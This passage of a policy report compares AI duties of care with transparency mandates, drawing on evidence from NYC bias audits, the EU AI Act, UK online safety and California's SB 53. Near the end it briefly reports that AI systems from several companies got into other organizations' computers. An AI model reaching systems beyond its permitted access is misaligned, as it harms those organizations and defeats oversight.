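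California's workplace-safety agency randomly selected some employers in high-injury industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar employers that had not been inspected. Injuries fell by 9.5 percent after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent, according to the US Department of Labor's review of the study. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment or business survival.

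The Department of Labor rates this evidence as moderate because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew names for inspection. Instead, they chose comparison employers by matching on industry, region and size. Some of those employers might have been on the list but not been inspected because an inspector decided not to go. But injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

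All 818 employers had the same legal duties, so the study measures the added effect of an inspection. A legal duty might reduce harm much less if nobody checks compliance.

The worked example assumed that a duty of care would protect 100 of the 500 wrongly rejected job applicants. A 9.5 percent reduction would protect about 48, and reversing the 16 percent rise in hospital accidents would protect about 69. Frakes and Gruber's best evidence suggests a number close to zero. The figure of 100 now looks optimistic, although a complete duty may well do more than one inspection or a change in damages. Exposure protected 65 people in the example when it was assumed to work as well as the mine-safety filings. The evidence therefore does not show that a general duty protects far more people than well-designed publicity, though those filings publicized breaches of a duty.

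### When companies answer a duty with paperwork

Unfair treatment by an employer is much harder to see than a missing guardrail. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that American employers exploited this difficulty. Civil rights laws banned discrimination but said little about how an employer should prevent it. Employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Over time, judges began to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

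*Symbolic compliance* means producing the documents a law asks for without changing the conduct it aims at. Edelman argues that the problem extends beyond companies that cheat. Many personnel managers sincerely believed in the procedures, but when courts adopted those procedures as the test of compliance, employers had in effect written their own standard.

The law professor Ari Waldman found the same process in privacy law. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) describes companies that treat privacy policies, impact assessments, audits and staff training as the goal, while changing little about the design of their products. Some buy the documents from compliance vendors. An impact assessment could make a company reconsider a product, but only if someone with the power to change the product reads the assessment.

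Edelman and Waldman show how a duty can become a formality, but not how often this happens. Their evidence is mainly about the behavior of companies, lawyers and courts, and it cannot be used to estimate how much discrimination or misuse of data there would have been without the laws. The California inspections are a useful counterexample because injuries fell as well as the number of missing documents.

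If courts accept documents as proof that a company met its duty of care, the duty becomes something like a transparency mandate, except that it costs more and outsiders may never see the documents. Colorado's repealed act created this risk by letting companies earn a presumption of reasonable care partly through paperwork. A legislature can reduce the risk by requiring results, such as the gap in scores between age groups, and by letting a regulator reject a worthless assessment.

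### The EU's risk-management duties

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to turn a duty of care for AI into tasks. It applies to developers of high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants. The developer must

1. identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. estimate those risks, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse;
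3. take account of problems that appear after the system is on the market;
4. adopt measures that bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

The developer must also test the system before selling it, against metrics chosen in advance, and repeat the whole process for as long as the system is in use. Under Article 9, the developer should first remove risks through better design, as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and lastly inform and train the deployer. The developer therefore can't use a warning as a substitute for a feasible design fix.

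A separate article requires the developer to examine its data for bias, so someone would have to look for unfair patterns in the accountant's case. The developer is still the first to judge whether a risk is "acceptable."

Companies do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties were due to apply to hiring, credit, education and similar uses from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

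The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are practical. The technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise developers, so keeping the original date would have raised costs without a matching benefit. This argument is reasonable if symbolic compliance is a serious concern, because companies without a standard or a supervisor would probably have produced many documents to protect themselves.

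The EU's data protection authorities (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) accepted that there were practical problems but were concerned about the delay, given how fast AI is changing. They asked legislators to minimize delays and to consider keeping the original dates for some obligations, such as transparency. For applicants, the postponement means 16 more months in which developers need not follow Article 9, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

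Some systems will be exempt for longer. A developer that sells the first copy of a system before the new deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Developers thus have a reason to launch early, and perhaps to put off improvements that would count as significant. Commercial software changes often, so many exemptions may be short.

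Even after 2027, enforcement may be weak. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024) criticizes the act for relying too much on companies to certify themselves and for its limited powers of oversight and investigation, and she recommends outside audits. She also found that the EU's two proposed liability directives focused on physical and other material damage and largely ignored harms such as bias. The European Commission has since dropped one of them, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

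The regulation that delayed these duties also created a new one by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can apply to general image generators as well as specialized "nudification" apps. A developer breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the developer has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures, which must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. It is much easier to test whether a filter stops these images than whether a hiring system is fair, so this duty may be less open to symbolic compliance.

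Nobody has yet measured whether a duty of care written for AI reduces harm. Colorado's duty never took effect, and Europe's duties for high-risk systems have not begun. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Researchers have not done before-and-after studies of these duties, as they have for the CARD Act and trans fat labels. The case for AI duties rests on theory and evidence from other fields.

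### Early results from Britain's online safety duties

The UK's Online Safety Act is the closest recent test of a duty of care. It covers online platforms in general, but many of the risks it addresses come from the AI systems that choose what users see. Since July 25, 2025, platforms that children are likely to use have had to assess the risks children face there and take proportionate measures to protect them. Platforms must prevent children from seeing the most harmful material, such as pornography and content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

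Ofcom, the regulator, surveyed children a few months before and after these duties took effect and reported the results in *Children's Online Experiences* (2026).

| What children reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw harmful content in the past four weeks, when shown a list of types | 70% | 73% |
| Saw one of the most harmful types | 30% | 31% |
| Saw something inappropriate that upset, scared or discomforted them | 29% | 24% |
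| Had to prove their age on a social media service | 41% | 51% |

The first three rows cover children aged 11 to 17, and the last covers those aged 8 to 17 with social media profiles. The share who saw the most harmful types of content did not fall, and reports of bullying content rose from 58 to 62 percent. Ofcom nevertheless suggests that the fall in upsetting content may indicate less of the very worst material.

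These surveys have no comparison group, so exposure might have risen more without the law. Children may also have become better at recognizing harmful content after the publicity about it. The second survey was only about four months after the duties began, which is early for companies that had to rebuild their systems. The results are weak evidence that the duties have failed, but they also give little support to the claim that the duties have succeeded.

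The duties had a much clearer effect on age checks. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 32 services completed over 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. All of the ten most popular pornography sites in the UK now check ages. Yet almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks, and some of those sites gained users as traffic fell at sites that complied. If a regulator can enforce a duty against only some companies, part of the harm may move to the others.

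Feeds changed less, with about 35 percent of children saying they had come across harmful content in a personal feed, compared with 37 percent before. Ofcom asked TikTok and YouTube how they would make their feeds safer, and said that neither had committed to significant changes, according to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*. Both companies maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. A regulator can easily establish whether a site checks ages, but a company has more room to dispute whether its feed is safe. The CARD Act's fee limits worked so well partly because banks had little room to dispute whether they were complying.

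Some evidence also suggests symbolic compliance. Among children who reported harmful content to a platform, the share told that the platform would look into it rose from 13 to 27 percent. But platforms removed a smaller share of the reported content, which the Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds* describes as a shift toward "process over outcome." Only about one in eight children who saw harmful content reported it, so these figures come from a small group. The removal rate may also have fallen because platforms received more reports about content that broke no rule.

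In June 2026, without waiting for better evidence, the British government announced that it would bar children under 16 from some social media services. The ban is expected to take effect in spring 2027. It leaves much less to a company's judgment about what is reasonable than a duty of care does.

### What a duty needs from disclosure

A court or regulator cannot punish a breach that it doesn't know about. Some patients file malpractice suits just to find out whether their doctor was negligent, which is expensive. In the example of the employer that could test its software for $40,000, raising the share of harm that leads to a successful claim from 10 to 50 percent made testing the cheaper choice. Notices, incident reports and access to records could all help raise that share. But as with letters about stolen data, the benefit depends on the duty, because if the law does not make the employer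 responsible for the harm, its expected legal cost stays at zero even when more harm is detected.

Europe's dispute over registration shows how a modest disclosure can support a duty. A developer whose system falls into a high-risk category can exempt itself from the AI Act's risk-management duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, but it must still register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement to save work. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that this would encourage developers to claim undeserved exemptions, because nobody would notice. Legislators kept the registration and shortened the form. Consumers may never look at the database, but regulators can use it to find suspicious exemptions and ask for the assessment behind each one.

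For AI, regulators also need records that only the company can make. Herbosch recommends thorough documentation and clear lines of responsibility, tied to existing liability and discrimination law, as a cheap way to deal with systems that are hard to explain. Unlike a statement that the company has a fairness policy, a record of applicants' scores, ages and outcomes would let an investigator find the gap that lost the accountant her chance, without understanding how the software works.

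Records can also discourage a company from looking for problems, since a test that finds a gap between age groups gives a future plaintiff evidence. A duty to test makes failing to look a breach, and the legislature can soften that duty for companies that find and fix their own problems, as Colorado's 2024 act did. A regulator that receives test results in confidence can act on them without disclosing them to competitors or plaintiffs, but the public then has to trust the regulator to act.

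## Compliance checks on AI transparency laws

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to test their hiring software for bias and publish the results. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It is a transparency mandate because it sets no limit on how biased the software may be, but unlike Colorado's 2026 act, it requires testing for bias. Researchers and state auditors have checked how many employers publish the audits and how reliable the audits are.

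### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if they have had it audited within the past year, published information about the audit and notified candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department enforces the law and can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The auditor must be independent of the employer and must compare applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The required comparisons do not include age, so even a perfect audit would have missed the problem with the software if the rejected accountant had applied in New York.

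The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 uses the ratio but does not adopt the 0.8 threshold.

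Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants uses a much higher cutoff, and a gap between groups at that cutoff may not show up at the median. The last two rows of this table are an invented example of such a tool.

| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
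|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the software advances | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.8 |
| Applicants scoring above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Applicants in the top 20 scores | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.33 |

An employer using the scoring tool could truthfully publish a ratio of 1.0 while interviewing three times as many men as women.

### Why a missing audit did not prove a violation

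For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audits and notices in October and November 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

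The law covers fewer tools than its name suggests, so these figures may overstate disobedience. It applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how much weight their managers give the output, and each employer judges that weight for itself.

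Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may have concluded that the law doesn't cover it, or may have notified applicants by email. Or it may have broken the law, for example by completing an audit and hiding the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which reason applies. So they could count the employers that complied but not the ones that broke the law.

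The students also emailed employers and got 26 replies. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits the students had missed. One said it used hiring software elsewhere but avoided using it for New York jobs because of the law. The law affected that employer's conduct, but applicants benefited only if its recruiters were fairer than the software, and no law requires an audit of recruiters.

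Some employers had a strong reason to hide a bad result, because a low impact ratio is useful evidence in a discrimination lawsuit against them. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a bad ratio raises an employer's chance of losing a $3 million lawsuit by five percentage points, an expected cost of $150,000. Fines for one violation total at most $547,500 a year. Hiding the audit is cheaper if the city has a 2 percent chance of catching the employer, because the expected fine is then about $11,000. At a 50 percent chance, the expected fine rises to about $274,000 and publishing becomes cheaper.

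The published figure thus matters largely because of discrimination law, but that law also gives employers a reason not to publish. The earlier examples of successful publicity mostly avoided this problem because government inspectors produced the figures, so a Los Angeles restaurant, for example, could not withhold its hygiene score.

The number of published audits grew slowly. A crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies by September 2024, two of which had since taken their audits down, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Gerchick and her co-authors spent hundreds of hours searching and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of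 it may fall outside the law.

### Whether the published audits are accurate and usable

Gerchick and colleagues found serious problems with the data used in the audits. When an employer doesn't have enough records of real applicants, the law allows "test data," which 16 percent of the reports used. Some auditors gave fake applicants randomly generated scores. Random scores favor no group except by chance, so the results of these audits have no clear connection with how the software treats real people.

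Missing information was much more common. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose the software also assessed 50 people whose sex was unknown. The published impact ratio would still be 0.8. If all 50 were women, the actual ratio would be 0.53 if the software rejected them all, since only 40 of 150 women would have been selected, and 1.2 if it advanced them all.

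Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That worst case assumes that everyone whose details are missing belongs to a single group. When they assumed instead that these people resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent. Even this milder assumption left a lot of uncertainty, because several audits had far more applicants with missing details than with known ones.

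Of the published audits, 53 percent included at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386 in the earlier audits. These findings differ less than they appear to, because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53 percent.

The law also lets employers rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same software. An employer can post an audit containing little or none of its own data, and readers usually can't tell. Pooling could hide differences between employers that matter to applicants, since one employer may interview half of its applicants and another only the top few.

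Applicants would struggle to use even an accurate audit. The students clicked through 17 pages on average looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often found neither. The audits were mostly tables with little explanation, and Wright and colleagues judged that none gave applicants enough information to decide whether to apply. Employers don't have to offer another kind of assessment unless a different law requires it, so the only sure way to avoid the software is to give up on the job. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, from one of the groups behind the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

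### How the city checked compliance

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results.

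All 32 companies had published something, so they were probably among the more careful employers. The comparison shows how much the city missed in public documents, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but its complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's information line, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city had received no complaints about the law by September 2024, but this was poor evidence of compliance, because complaints were often misdirected and most applicants would not have known they had anything to complain about.

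The department agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and to part of another. It promised to handle complaints better and get more technical help, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells these bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defense because it had hardly looked for any.

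Enforcement may now be getting stricter. The department has more money, more staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet, but warned employers not to treat this as a sign of low risk. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

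### Training data in California

California's AB 2013, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Among other things, they must describe the sources and disclose whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published documents in response, though with very different amounts of detail. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the law to show how disclosure can fail even when companies comply, and sort the failures into three gaps.

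The specification gap is the difference between the information a disclosure law requires and the information needed to achieve its purpose. AB 2013's supporters hoped it would help with privacy, copyright and bias, but each of these aims needs more information than the law requires.

| Someone who wants to know | What AB 2013 requires | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model trained on her novel | Whether the data include any copyrighted material | A way to ask whether the data include that book |
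| Whether a model trained on her personal details | Whether the data include any personal information | A way to ask about her own details |
| Whether the data represent the people a system will serve | A general account of the sources | A large random sample, or all of the data |

Google states that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which doesn't tell a novelist whether her book was used. Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues judge that none is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data, or to change how companies train their models.

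Part of this gap came from lobbying. The first version of the bill required "a description" of the data, but legislators weakened this to "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility. They also let developers give a general range instead of the number of data points. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forced the company to speak and give away trade secrets. xAI also argued that the law does not explain how consumers would benefit from the information. Shen and colleagues, who favor better disclosure, make a similar criticism.

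More detail would narrow the first gap but would help less with bias than one might expect. A developer can train a fair model on unrepresentative data by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and good data do not guarantee a fair model. Someone worried about biased decisions would learn more from a test of the finished system, such as New York's impact ratio, than from a description of its training data.

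California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format for disclosures. The state attorney general can probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue only if she lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is hard to show. Like New York's employers, developers also have an incentive to stay silent, because admitting to using copyrighted books makes them easier to sue for infringement.

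False statements about training data are also hard to detect. A model can learn from a book without ever repeating it, and it can produce a passage word for word that was not in its training data, so outsiders can't establish from its answers whether it was trained on a given text. Only someone with access to the data could check many of the disclosures AB 2013 requires.

Shen and colleagues argue that nutrition labels, which supporters of AI disclosure often cite as a model, have the same enforcement problem. In 1994, the FDA tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture then stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue, though competitors can. The juice company POM Wonderful,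 for example, won the right to sue Coca-Cola over the label on a juice that was supposed to contain pomegranate.

Trans fat labels probably helped to remove most trans fat from American food, even though official enforcement of food labels was weak. One likely reason is that a rival company, a journalist or a lawyer can buy a packet of biscuits and have a laboratory test it. Nobody can check a model's training data this way, so weak official enforcement may do more damage to AI disclosures than it did to food labels, unless the law also gives outsiders a way to check them.

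The impact gap is the gap between providing information and changing conduct, and it remains even when a disclosure is detailed and true. Most people can't make sense of a long list of datasets. Even if they could, they might find no better product to switch to, because most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies can also respond by changing the label instead of the product. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting sesame is less risky for a company than leaving it out. AI developers could similarly declare that their data "may include" everything.

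Shen and colleagues recommend choosing one clear purpose for each disclosure, standardizing the format, and writing for journalists, researchers and litigants, who can interpret the information for everyone else. The EU already has a standard template for summaries of training data, and its fines can reach millions of euros, which should help with the second gap. It is still unclear whether the template's contents are informative enough to change anything.

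### What companies disclose when the choice is theirs

Laws such as AB 2013 cover only a few topics, and companies decide what else to publish about AI. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere started in 2023, compares how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. Its data indicators include the size of the training data, how the developer processed it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The index makes it harder for a developer to pass off vague statements as openness. But Shen and colleagues point out that the purpose of each extra disclosure is unclear. A developer could raise its score by thoroughly describing a dangerous model.

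Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied large companies in general, not just AI developers. They collected 539 public documents from the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from each. A language model searched the documents for statements acknowledging any of 24 risks from AI, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and human reviewers checked every classification. A company got credit for recognizing that a risk exists or is relevant, even if it described no response.

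| Group | Companies that acknowledged no AI risk | Average number of risks acknowledged, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 largest companies | 32% | 2.9 |
| 1,000 largest companies (estimate) | 62% | 1.1 |

The estimate of 62 percent has a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Among the 100 largest companies, the risk acknowledged most often was discrimination (41 companies), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35). None acknowledged that competition might push developers to release unsafe AI, although a panel of 272 experts had rated this among the most severe risks. Across all the risks, companies were no more likely to mention severe ones than less severe ones. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and 2 acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals.

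These results measure mostly voluntary disclosure, so they are not evidence that companies broke a law. They also don't show how well companies manage their risks, since a company may manage a risk carefully without writing about it, or write about a risk and do nothing. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was a listed company when the researchers drew it in December 2025, so the study provides little evidence about the most advanced models.

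The results are still useful evidence against the theory of unraveling, because a company doesn't stand out by staying silent when most others do the same. Saeri and colleagues add that companies get little credit for acknowledging AI risks and may attract criticism for it.

A mandate could change this. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent compared with similar European ones. The requirement set no limit on emissions, so this is another case, besides trans fat, in which disclosure seems to have worked without a new rule on conduct. But companies can measure emissions in standard units and compare them from year to year, which they can't do with a sentence acknowledging that AI can discriminate.

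Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was for. Without that information, an outsider can't judge whether the measure is adequate. Saeri and colleagues therefore want standard reports in which companies name the risks they face and link each one to the measures that address it. A company could still fill in such a report with general statements, so the proposal would work best for risks that have an agreed test.

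### What better laws could repair

Many of these failures come from how legislators wrote the laws or how agencies enforced them. A better law could avoid these failures, so they are not good evidence against disclosure in general. Other failures would remain even under the best possible disclosure law.

| Problem | Possible repair | Could a duty of care have the same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Make every employer that uses hiring software file a statement with the city | Yes, if its scope is just as vague |
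| Audits are scattered, and new ones overwrite old ones | Keep all audits in a public archive | No, because it doesn't depend on the public finding them |
| Auditors use fake or incomplete data | Set standards for the data and the calculation | Yes, if courts accept a poor test as reasonable care |
| Nobody looks for violations | Fund an agency to do so | Yes |
| Outsiders can't check training data | Let a regulator inspect it | Yes, if the case depends on the data |
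| Applicants can't avoid the software | None through disclosure alone | No, because the employer has to act |
| An employer publishes a bad result and changes nothing | None through disclosure alone | No, if reasonable care requires a fix |

Gerchick and colleagues propose several of these repairs, including a central archive, a standard format and audits that cover more groups. If New York adopted them all and also required audits to cover age, the accountant's employer would have to publish, say, an impact ratio of 0.6 for older applicants. This would be a big improvement on Colorado's 2026 act, since a lawyer or journalist could find the gap. But the employer could keep using the software without violating Local Law 144. Any pressure to stop would come from bad publicity or from discrimination law, which regulates conduct.

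States have begun to combine transparency requirements and duties of care in different ways. Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's Local Law 144 but requires notices instead of audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. The audits were the most informative part of Local Law 144, and the notices were the part job seekers were least able to use. Connecticut courts may, however, consider an employer's testing as evidence in a discrimination case. In Illinois, by contrast, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. Employers there must also notify employees that they use AI. The state has postponed its detailed rules on the notices, but the ban on discriminatory effects applies without them.

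Weak enforcement would undermine duties of care as well as transparency mandates, though New York's record is sometimes used to argue for replacing the mandates with duties. The worked example of 500 wrongly rejected applicants assumed that every employer sent a notice but only some obeyed the duty. The comparison below assumes equal compliance with both.

| Share of employers that comply | People a notice protects | People a duty protects |
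|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 200 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 2 | 20 |

Poor compliance shrinks both columns in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which approach protects more people. The tenfold difference depends on the assumption that employers who take care cut wrongful rejections by 40 percent. If the reduction were only 4 percent, the two columns would be identical.

In practice, companies might not comply equally with transparency mandates and duties of care. A duty of care can be easier to enforce if injured people have the right to sue, which Local Law 144 does not give them. But enforcing one is more work for a regulator. City staff in New York had to compare a published document with a list of requirements, and they missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found. To enforce a duty of care, they would have to decide whether an employer had tested its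 software well enough and done enough about the results. A regulator with no more staff than Colorado budgeted for its 2026 act would probably leave a duty of care largely unenforced.

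## Case reports from frontier AI transparency laws

Judging whether a company took reasonable care is hard for a small office. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, is easier to enforce because the attorney general can compare what a developer did with what it promised in its own safety framework. The law took effect in January 2026. In its first year, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, AI systems from several companies got into other organizations' computers without triggering the law's reporting rules, and the attorney general sued OpenAI under much older laws.

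### From reasonable care to a published plan

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed a duty of care on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have required a way to shut a model down and a yearly audit by an outside party.

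Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that other critics argued the bill's threshold would go out of date, covering routine work while missing capable models trained with less computing power.

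These objections concern which models a law should cover, not whether developers should owe a duty of care. SB 53 still uses a computing threshold but drops the duty, so the stated reasons for the veto do not explain why it was dropped. The Carnegie Endowment says state bills more widely shifted from liability toward transparency after the veto, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. As in Colorado, legislators seem to have settled for what they could pass.

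| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer's own framework |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training for a first violation that causes harm, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

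For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the vetoed bill's maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risk, protect their models from theft, and manage the risks of models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

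The developer must then follow the framework. This makes SB 53 more than a transparency mandate, because a developer that breaks its framework violates the law even if it admits doing so. But the developer decides how demanding the framework is. Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts test every new model for hacking ability, and another promises to consider outside testing "where appropriate." If both release similar models without outside testing, only the first has broken the law.

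Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send that office a summary of the risks from internal use. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

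*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls SB 53 the first law of its kind. Only the attorney general can seek fines under it, up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the large-developer group, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, which is less than a short delay to an important product would cost.

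Legislators weakened the bill shortly before they passed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the late amendments, which cut the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some types of reportable incidents to those that cause harm. Another amendment removed developers' risk assessments of internal models from public view, leaving only confidential summaries for the state. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society and labor groups supported the bill.

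The amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press points out that this excludes thousands of other employees, as well as freelancers, temporary workers and board members. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed that the company was ignoring its framework would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Whistleblowers matter here because outsiders can read the framework but usually can't see whether anyone follows it.

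Supporters of SB 53 do not claim that it makes models safe by itself. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A Brookings article describes the hope that disclosure will supply the information future AI policy needs. Both are versions of the argument that disclosure prepares for a duty, which also lay behind the "trust but verify" advice to Newsom.

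### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California passed SB 53. The bill, as it stood in September 2025, would have required developers to report incidents that created only a potential for serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

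Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that draws on the other two, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026). KPMG suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice, but warns that the federal government may try to override them. The Washington think tank CSIS sees a consensus forming around laws that make developers publish and implement safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts (*Toward a Federal Framework*).

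This agreement makes compliance cheaper but the laws harder to evaluate. Even if one state had enacted SB 1047's duty of care and another SB 53's framework, both laws would have covered mostly the same developers and models, so researchers could not have compared them as they compared states with and without breach laws. Because no state has a frontier duty of care, there is also no record of how courts would apply one.

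### Two complaints about a broken framework

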